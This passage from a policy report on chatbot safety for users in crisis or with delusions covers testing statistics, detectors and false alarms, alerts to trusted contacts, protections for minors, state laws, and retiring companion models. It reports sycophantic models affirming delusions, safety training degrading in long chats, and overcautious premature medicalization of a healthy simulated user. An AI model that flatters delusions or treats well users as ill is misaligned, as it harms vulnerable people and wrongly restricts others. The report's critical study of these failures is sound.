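A large service could realistically have a million such conversations a week, judging by OpenAI's estimates of users in distress. At that volume, a rate of 0.1% would still mean about 1,000 failures a week. The true number could be much smaller, even zero, but the test can't rule out 1,000. To lower the upper limit to 10 a week, the developer would need about 300,000 trials without a failure.

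The trials also have to be independent. A developer could reach 3,000 trials by running 30 scripts 100 times each, but a model often gives much the same answer every time. Nicholls and colleagues repeated two of their tests five times, and the model's stance barely changed. If each script always produced the same result, the developer would effectively have only 30 trials, and the upper limit would be 9.5%. New scripts are therefore much more useful than repeats.

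The judge's errors also matter. If it misses a fifth of failures, 3,000 independent trials with no flagged failures put the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.125% instead of 0.1%. If it also wrongly flags 1% of good conversations, a perfect chatbot would get about 30 flags, so people would have to read the flagged conversations before applying a limit of zero failures.

Someone must also decide what counts as a failure. In Liao and colleagues' study, 10% of conversations with Claude Sonnet 5 had at least five red flags, but 46.7% had at least one. A developer that tolerated no red flags could not have released any of the products in that study. It makes more sense to allow no cases of encouraging self-harm or supplying dangerous information in a very large number of trials, and a low but achievable rate of milder failures, such as an awkward or late referral.

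Testers should also set a limit on false alarms. Claude Haiku 4.5 treated the man in Sterna and colleagues' script as possibly ill on day 3, and on 28 of the 30 days it recommended that he step away from the chatbot. The researchers call this premature medicalization. The man became psychotic later in the script, but many real people who sleep badly and have a strange experience do not. Wrongly treating 1% of 800 million weekly users as ill would affect 8 million people every week, and some might stop mentioning their troubles to anyone. Testers therefore need simulated users who are well, including novelists, religious believers and people with an odd but harmless hobby.

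### What developers report

A developer usually describes its tests of a new model in a system card, a document published with the release. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* cites a claim in the Raines' lawsuit that OpenAI's card for GPT-5 revealed a "woefully inadequate system of testing" for behaviors that could lead to users' deaths. This is one side's allegation, and no court has decided the case. Nicholls and colleagues note that Anthropic's safety evaluations have used "prefilling", which resembles their own method of placing an earlier conversation before the test message.

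Even detailed cards would be hard to compare if each company wrote its own test conversations and chose its own judge. A score of 99% safe replies could result from a good model or from easy questions. Independent tests that use the same conversations for each company's model allow a fairer comparison.

| Harm | What the test counted | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusion (Aquilina and colleagues) | Turns that confirmed a delusion | GPT-5.5: under 5% | Claude Haiku 4.5: under 5% |
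| Suicidal crisis (Liao and colleagues) | Conversations with at least five red flags | GPT-5.5: 16.7% | Claude Sonnet 5: 10.0% |
| Emotional reliance (*DelusionEval*) | Replies that built up a relationship, for example through romantic feelings | GPT-5.4: 11.1% | Claude Opus 4.7: 27.0% |

Neither company does better on all three. The last row is the weakest evidence because it covers how the chatbot wrote, not whether anyone came to rely on it. An impersonal, efficient assistant might still create dependence by always being available. For system cards to be useful on these harms, developers would need to run at least one shared test on the finished product and publish the result, the number of conversations, the scoring guide and the judge's error rate.

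### What only a staged release can show

A simulated user can't become dependent on a chatbot, so some harms will appear only when real people use it. Sterna and colleagues' 30-day script made the simulated man's sleep, work and friendships get worse regardless of what the chatbot wrote. Testing before release can show that a chatbot flatters, discourages other friendships or begs users to stay, but not whether this leaves people lonelier after six months, which depends on what they do with the rest of their time.

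In a staged release, the developer gives the new version to a small, randomly chosen group of users and compares them with people who still have the old one. For a chatbot with 800 million weekly users, a 1% group would be 8 million people. At the rate OpenAI estimates, about 5,600 of them would show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, far more than any researcher has simulated. People in the group would also have delusions, languages and habits that nobody writing a test script had thought of.

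The developer would have to measure more than user satisfaction. It could count the people in each group who talk to the chatbot through the night, return to the same belief for weeks or write that they have stopped seeing friends. It could also survey both groups about loneliness and dependence after one, three and six months. It would also need to follow up with people who stop using the chatbot, or the results would leave out those who quit because it frightened them.

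The main drawback is that a developer that releases a new model every few months will have replaced the one being tested before a six-month comparison ends. The developer could keep a small group on the older version for longer, or introduce the features most likely to create dependence, such as memory and a romantic voice, more slowly than the rest. A staged release is also an experiment on people, some of them ill, so it is defensible only for a chatbot that has already passed the simulated tests, and only if the developer has decided beforehand which results would make it stop the release.

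## Protecting users once the chatbot is in use

Once a chatbot is in use, users' safety depends on what the developer notices in live conversations and how it responds. Responses can range from a more careful reply to alerting someone who knows the user. Partnership on AI (2026), a non-profit that wants shared guidance for AI companies, observes that chatbot products detect and respond to risks to users in different and often opaque ways.

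### Noticing danger over many messages

Many safeguards begin with a classifier, a small model that scans a conversation for signs of danger. Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* describes one on Claude.ai that looks for possible suicidal thoughts and for fictional scenarios about suicide or self-harm. Including fiction helps with two of the six test cases, the invitation and the novel, because in both the danger is part of a story.

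It is often hard to tell from a single message that a user is in danger. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes a hypothetical user who says he can drive around the clock because he went two nights without sleep and realized he was invincible. The company conceded that ChatGPT might miss the danger, or treat the claim as playful and reinforce it by asking curious questions.

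OpenAI published that post in August 2025, the month the Raines sued. More seriously, the company also acknowledged in it that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might point to a helpline when a user first mentioned suicide, but many messages later give an answer that broke its own rules.

In October 2025 OpenAI reported that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in a new set of difficult long conversations. Seven months later it was still working to improve that reliability. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. A separate model writes the notes, OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. They help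 when a user mentions despair in one chat and in the next asks a question that would look harmless by itself.

In OpenAI's own tests, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, and a wrong note could make the model respond too cautiously to someone who has given no cause for concern. The notes cover only self-harm and harm to others. If the man who said he was being watched opened a new chat the next day to ask about hidden cameras, this system would probably not give the model any record of the plot he had described.

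### What a flag is worth

OpenAI sees signs of suicidal planning or intent in 0.15% of users in a given week. Suppose that this share of users is at risk and, using invented figures, that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. A better detector might wrongly flag only 0.1%.

| Per 100,000 users | 1% wrong flags | 0.1% wrong flags |
|---|---|---|
| At risk and flagged | 135 | 135 |
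| At risk and missed | 15 | 15 |
| Not at risk but flagged | about 999 | about 100 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 12% | 57% |

The first detector classifies roughly 99% of people correctly, but seven of its eight flags are wrong because people who are not at risk outnumber those who are by more than 600 to one. OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote, explaining that a system has to tolerate some false alarms to find a useful share of the dangerous conversations.

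Wrong flags would also reach many different people over time. If 1% of users who were never at risk were wrongly flagged each week, and each week's errors were independent, 41% of these users would get at least one wrong flag in a year. At 0.1% a week, about 5% would.

The right-hand column is optimistic because it assumes that the better detector still catches 90% of the people at risk. Developers often reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence, which means missing more people. When Moore and colleagues had a model label chat logs for suicidal or violent thoughts, they wanted fewer false labels, so they accepted only scores of at least nine out of ten, compared with seven for most labels, knowing they would miss some real cases. If the stricter detector here caught only 60% of people at risk, 47% of its flags would be correct, but it would miss 60 people in every 100,000 instead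 of 15.

Flagging individual messages is even less reliable. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts and 0.01% contain possible signs of psychosis or mania. At the first detector's error rates, only about 4% of flags for suicidal thoughts would be correct, and fewer than 1% of flags for psychosis or mania. Developers therefore have both a clinical reason and a strong statistical reason to judge whole conversations.

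### Matching the response to the certainty

Responding to a flag is justified if the expected good outweighs the expected harm. The first detector produces 7.4 wrong flags for every correct one, so a response is worthwhile only if it helps a person at risk more than 7.4 times as much as it hurts someone flagged by mistake. With the second detector, the ratio falls to 0.74. A gentler reply easily meets the 7.4 threshold, but an unexpected message to a user's mother may not.

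| How sure the developer is | What it can justify | What a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|
| No flag at all | Not affirming far-fetched claims, not begging users to stay | Almost nothing |
| About 1 flag in 8 is correct | A more careful reply, a safer model, a helpline banner | A reply that seems overcautious |
| A little over half are correct | A direct question about safety, a pause in role-play, review by a trained person | A broken story, or a stranger reading a private chat |
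| A trained reviewer sees serious danger | An alert to a person the user has chosen | Embarrassment, a quarrel, lost trust |
| Clear and immediate danger to life | Emergency services | A frightening and unwanted visit |

A developer can often become more certain whether a flagged user is at risk by having the chatbot ask. Suppose 12% of flagged users are at risk of suicide, and the chatbot asks all flagged users about suicidal thoughts. If 80% of those at risk say yes, along with 2% of the others, about 84% of the people who say yes would be at risk. Some people will hide their thoughts, so the chatbot should stay careful with those who say no. Asking works much less well for delusions, because a man who wrongly believes he is being watched would honestly answer that he isn't deluded.

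Human reviewers can't replace this kind of sorting. With 800 million users, the first detector would produce about 9 million flags a week. If each flag took five minutes to review, the company would need about 19,000 full-time reviewers.

### Answering a delusion without a quarrel

A delusion resists contrary evidence by definition, so a chatbot that argues with it is unlikely to change the user's mind. The user may also lose trust in the chatbot and decide that it is part of a plot against him, or switch to a more agreeable one. This is why clinicians acknowledge the distress but don't endorse the belief.

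Some of the behaviors that Liao and colleagues counted as protective are practical ways to do this. They organized the behaviors around Mental Health First Aid, a training program for helping people in a crisis. Besides referring the user to help, a chatbot can listen without judgement, offer a safer way of seeing the situation, steady the user, and encourage contact with other people. They chose these behaviors for suicidal users, but a chatbot can do all of them without endorsing a belief.

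OpenAI had clinicians write ideal replies and rate its models. It also published a sample reply to a user who thinks aircraft are targeting him and stealing his thoughts. ChatGPT thanks him for explaining how he feels and acknowledges that he is scared. Without disputing that he saw something in the sky, it tells him that no aircraft or outside force can steal or insert thoughts, and suggests stress as another explanation. It has him name things he can see, touch and hear, suggests people to contact, and asks what frightens him most.

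The flat denial is the riskiest part. It may steady someone who is begging for help and already half doubts his fear, but someone who is firmly convinced may hear it as the start of an argument. The reply is also very long for somebody in a panic. It ends by inviting him to keep talking to the chatbot, which weakens the suggestion that he talk to someone else.

A reply to the man who believes he is being watched could be much shorter. The chatbot might acknowledge how exhausting it is to feel unsafe at home, say that nothing he has described shows a plot, and ask when he last slept and who could come over tonight. It should decline to help him log his neighbors' movements, because helping would treat the plot as real even if the chatbot added a disclaimer. If he asks whether it believes him, it can honestly say it believes he is frightened but doesn't think his neighbors are plotting.

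A conversation that has already gone wrong is harder to fix. Anthropic had its models continue real conversations in which earlier Claude models might have been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected course in 10% of them, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. In a similar test with conversations about suicide and other mental health struggles, Opus responded appropriately 91% of the time.

The low figures may exaggerate the problem, because Anthropic included conversations that may not have needed correcting. But the company attributes Haiku's better result to training that emphasized pushback. Users could find that pushback excessive, and Anthropic had reduced it in Opus. Making a chatbot more pleasant can evidently make it less willing to disagree.

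### Changing the model, the session or the story

If the model in use is likely to reply badly, the developer can switch to another. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that ChatGPT would send some conversations showing acute distress to a reasoning model, which OpenAI says follows safety guidelines more consistently. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that the switch applies to one message at a time and that ChatGPT will tell users which model is active if they ask.

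Switching to another model by mistake does little harm, so a switch is a suitable response even when a flag is uncertain. But the new model has to continue from the old one's replies, and a sudden change of tone just after the user has confessed something may feel like a rejection. Telling users about the switch before they ask would at least explain the change.

ChatGPT also suggests breaks during very long sessions, although OpenAI's published results don't show the effect of these reminders alone. A reminder after three continuous hours would never reach someone who opens the app 50 times a day for ten minutes each time, or more than eight hours in total. A daily limit would apply to that person, but it could also end a conversation at a bad moment, so a sensible limit would leave crisis help available after the time runs out.

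A chatbot's stored notes about a user may carry a delusion into a new chat, but they may also show that the user is in danger. OpenAI keeps its safety summaries separate from ordinary personalization. Separating the two would let a developer stop giving the chatbot notes about a user's grand theory but keep a note that he had talked of hurting himself.

A developer can limit role-play in a similar way. OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* describes a setting that makes the chatbot more cautious about content such as sexual, romantic or violent role-play. For the woman who received the invitation, a pause in the story would matter more than a permanent ban. The chatbot could step out of character, ask plainly whether she was thinking about dying, and return to the romance only if it was safe.

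### Bringing in another person

The simplest way to involve a person is to tell the user whom to contact. Anthropic's classifier triggers a banner with helplines from ThroughLine, whose directory covers more than 170 countries. This protects privacy well, but the user still has to contact the helpline.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult user nominate another adult to be alerted if the user may be at serious risk of self-harm. The nominee has a week to accept. If automated monitoring detects a serious risk, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small, specially trained team then aims to review the case within an hour. If the reviewers agree that it is serious, the contact gets a brief message, without a transcript, saying that self-harm came up in a concerning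 way and asking them to check in.

This design addresses much of the false-alarm problem, because a person checks every alert and users choose in advance who may receive one. But it misses many of the people most in need. Someone with no close friends has nobody to nominate, and a man who is suspicious of his family won't choose his brother. Users can also remove their contact at any time, even during a crisis. Trusted Contact responds only to self-harm, so it would not alert a relative to a delusion.

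Parents can receive alerts about acute distress in teenagers with linked accounts. OpenAI may notify the police of an imminent threat to other people, but in August 2025 it said it was not reporting self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy. Anthropic has procedures for assessing how specific and imminent a suicide risk is when users or third parties raise concerns with it.

A bill described in a California State Assembly analysis would have gone further. It would have required operators to monitor companion chats for "credible crisis expressions" and pause the conversation so a human moderator could decide what happened next. A pause makes sense if the moderator arrives within minutes, but if nobody comes, the user has lost the only conversation partner available at that moment.

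### How companies treat minors

Character.AI made the most drastic change when it ended open-ended chat for users under 18 in late 2025. Many teenagers have other options, and a Pew Research Center study that Duffy cites found that nearly a third of American teenagers use chatbots daily. Adults can still use Character.AI, which did worst in the tests Liao and colleagues ran in 2026, after the ban.

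Anthropic requires users of Claude.ai to be at least 18 and to confirm this when they sign up. If a user mentions being younger, a classifier flags the account for review, and Anthropic closes the account if it confirms that the user is a minor. The company was also developing a classifier to detect subtler signs that a user is underage. OpenAI allows teenagers to use its chatbot but adds parental controls, age verification and limits on sensitive content. The setting that limits sensitive content doesn't let parents read conversations. Google has pointed to the crisis-line protections in its AI search features.

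Age estimation also produces false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one user in ten is a minor, and that a system identifies 90% of minors but mistakes 10% of adults for minors. Half of the people it treats as minors would be adults. This is tolerable if adults can easily correct the mistake, but proving their age may mean giving an identity document to a company that already holds their most private conversations.

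### Self-reported and independent results

Most of the published figures on how well these protections work come from the companies themselves. Outside testers have checked some of the same products. For example, Common Sense Media (2026) reviewed Claude for use by teenagers. The first four rows of the table are self-reported, and the last two are independent.

| Published by | Who or what judged the replies | Result |
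|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Its own automated tests | Replies met its standards in 91% of hard cases about suicide and self-harm, up from 77%, and 92% of hard mental health cases, up from 27% |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Clinicians it worked with | 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Its own tests | Safe replies in long conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50% |
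| Anthropic | Its own tests | Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single high-risk messages and in 86% of longer scenarios |
| Liao and colleagues | GPT-5.4, following their scoring guide | An average of 2.1 red flags per conversation for GPT-5.5, 1.4 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 15.1 for companion apps |
| Common Sense Media | Its own testers | Claude's crisis help held firm under pressure, but it often misjudged when to inform, listen or refer |

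The independent results support the claim that ChatGPT and Claude handle crises better than companion apps do, but they don't confirm the size of the improvements OpenAI reports. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate, so an improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. Its clinicians also agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of judgements about whether a reply was acceptable.

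OpenAI's figures are a reason for caution about such announcements. In August 2025 the company wrote that GPT-5 had reduced poor replies in mental health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o. Two months later it disclosed that the August version had met OpenAI's standards in only 27% of its hard mental health cases. Both statements can be true because the second test was deliberately difficult, but few readers of the August announcement would have expected such a low result.

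Common Sense Media concluded that teenagers should not use Claude for mental health advice or emotional support, despite its strengths in a crisis. These results all concern what chatbots write. They don't show whether a banner led anyone to call a helpline or whether users who saw one were better off a month later.

### What the law requires

American states have moved faster than Congress to regulate chatbots. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot laws*, count 11 states with chatbot laws as of June 2026. Many of the duties in these laws have not taken effect yet.

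New York's first law on AI companions applies to systems that simulate a sustained human relationship. Operators must detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). They must also tell users at the start of an interaction, and at least every three hours, that they are not talking to a human (The Indian Express, *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children*). Violations can cost up to $15,000 a day (Mitrani, *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*).

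California's SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. Operators must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm, refer users who express thoughts of either to crisis services, and publish details of the protocol. An operator that knows a user is a minor must also remind them to take a break at least every three hours. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

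| Law | Position in December 2026 | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | In force since November 5, 2025 | Suicide detection, crisis referrals, reminders that the chatbot is not human |
| California, SB 243 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Published crisis protocol, break reminders for known minors |
| Tennessee, SB 1580 / HB 1580 | In force since July 1, 2026 | AI systems may not pose as licensed mental health professionals |
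| Oregon, SB 1546, and Washington, HB 2225 | Start January 1, 2027 | Rules for companion chatbots, including crisis interruptions in Oregon |
| New York, Article 48 | Starts January 1, 2027 | Bans 12 kinds of companion features for minors |
| California, Adam's Law (SB 1119) | Takes effect January 1, 2027, with most duties from July 1 | Risk assessments, parental controls, time limits and audits |
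| Idaho, SB 1297, and Nebraska, LB 525 | Start July 1, 2027 | Safety and transparency duties for conversational AI |

The dates for the smaller states come from Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* and WashU Law. Oregon will also let individuals sue for $1,000 per violation. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that Arizona's governor vetoed a similar bill.

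The two oldest laws focus on suicide and self-harm, so it isn't clear that either would require a chatbot to do anything for the watched man. From July 2027, SB 243 also requires operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. That number will be hard to interpret, because an operator whose chatbot shows a helpline to everyone who mentions a bad day would report more referrals than one whose chatbot shows it only to people who need it.

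Adam's Law addresses the causes of these harms much more directly. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* explains that the law replaces SB 243's duties toward minors. Operators must take reasonable measures to keep chatbots from simulating romantic interest in children, claiming to be conscious, encouraging emotional reliance or flattering them excessively. By default, a child gets at most one hour of continuous use and two hours a day. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

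If an operator knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of chatbot conversations, the law also requires it to preserve the relevant records for at least three years, which helps families learn what happened. Operators must check users' ages unless they give every user the protections meant for children. The California State Senate describes the check as a signal that reveals only the user's age bracket.

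New York's Article 48, which the governor signed on October 28, 2026, is even stricter. According to New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), it covers any generative AI that gives ongoing, adaptive responses in natural language, with exceptions for uses such as customer service. It would cover general assistants as well as companion apps. It bans these systems from flattering minors, claiming a personal relationship with them or encouraging them to keep secrets, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. A user's statement that they are an adult isn't sufficient proof of age, so a sign-up confirmation like Anthropic's would not be enough by itself.

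Two of its bans could interfere with protecting a teenager. One forbids the chatbot from using health or personal information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours before. Read literally, this would rule out OpenAI's safety summaries for minors. The other forbids unprompted questions about the user's emotions that go beyond a direct response. If a student's homework question showed signs of despair, the chatbot might not ask whether the student was safe. The state's attorney general can issue rules and should use them to clearly exempt crisis detection.

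The Associated Press's *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026) quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, who asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". AFP's *New York passes law restricting minors' use of AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the industry group Tech:NYC also called the wording vague and said that safety should not mean cutting children off from tools that help them learn. Clearer definitions would resolve the vagueness and much of the concern about learning, because a chatbot can help children learn without claiming to be their romantic partner.

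The boldest official demands to protect adults with delusions came in a December 2025 letter from 42 state attorneys general to companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Character.AI and Replika. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* reports that the attorneys general wanted clear policies and training on delusional or overly agreeable replies, more safety testing, recall procedures, and a separation between revenue goals and decisions about model safety. They gave the companies until January 16, 2026, to commit to changes. OpenAI said it was reviewing the letter and shared the officials' concerns, while Google declined to comment. The letter created no new legal duty, but two of the states that signed it, Florida and West Virginia, later sued OpenAI.

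### Autonomy, privacy and users who stop confiding

Some adults don't want a company to protect them from their own conversations. A novelist may need a bleak scene, and a lonely man may know that his companion is software. If the chatbot keeps asking whether they are all right, it treats them as patients. This objection is strongest against measures that take away an option, such as a ban on romance for adults. It is much weaker against a chatbot that declines to confirm a user's belief in a conspiracy, since freedom of choice doesn't include a right to have one's beliefs affirmed.

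Users can also decide in advance what a chatbot should do if they become unwell. A woman with bipolar disorder might arrange while she is well for a chatbot to contact her sister if she shows signs of mania. Trusted Contact doesn't cover mania, and it lets users remove the contact at any time, so she could remove her sister during an episode. A developer could offer a version in which removal takes effect after a few days. The user would choose this delay herself, so the chatbot would be following her judgement rather than the company's.

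Privacy is harder to protect because a detector has to scan every user to find a few people. If the system includes human review, strangers may also read some of the most personal things a user has written. The best response is to limit what each part of the system can do. Safety notes can expire, alerts can leave out the conversation, and companies can avoid using either for advertising. Article 48 requires companies to immediately delete the information used for age checks, with narrow exceptions, and to offer at least one way to check age that needs no government identification or preserves anonymity.

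Users who fear that the chatbot will alert someone may stop confiding in it. A suicidal person could then have nobody to tell, and the company, seeing fewer warning signs, might think the danger had fallen. Nobody knows how many users would react this way. Companies can reduce the fear by explaining in plain language what triggers an alert, who reads the chat and what the person contacted will be told. They can also respond to most warning signs within the conversation instead of alerting someone.

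For many teenagers in distress, a parent is the best person to help, but for a few, the parent may be the cause. A system that can only alert a parent is unsafe for those teenagers, so it should also be able to offer a counselor or another trusted adult.

### When a companion changes or disappears

Safeguards can also cause distress. In February 2023 Replika's maker removed erotic role-play, and users who regarded the chatbot as a partner said it had turned cold overnight. The company later restored the feature for existing users. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, but after many users protested, it restored GPT-4o for paying users within days. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in 2026.

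A developer that abruptly withdraws a companion chatbot could cause some of the harm it wants to prevent, because the people most upset by a sudden change may include those at the greatest risk. Grief over the loss may show how dependent some users had become, but people can suffer badly from losing something that was also harming them.

Keeping the old model forever isn't a good answer either. GPT-4o affirmed delusions far more often than some of its successors, and a developer that left it running would have to explain that decision to the family of the next user it harmed. Developers also can't let every unhappy user block a model's retirement, because users are likely to become loyal to a sycophantic model whether or not it is good for them.

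Developers can still withdraw a companion more gently. They can give users several weeks' notice, let them save their conversations, and reduce the intensity of a role-play relationship in stages. They can watch for signs of crisis around the time of the change and make human help easy to reach. They should stop dangerous replies, such as those encouraging a user to die, the same day. They can keep the companion's familiar name, voice and sense of humor longer, since changing these is seldom urgent.
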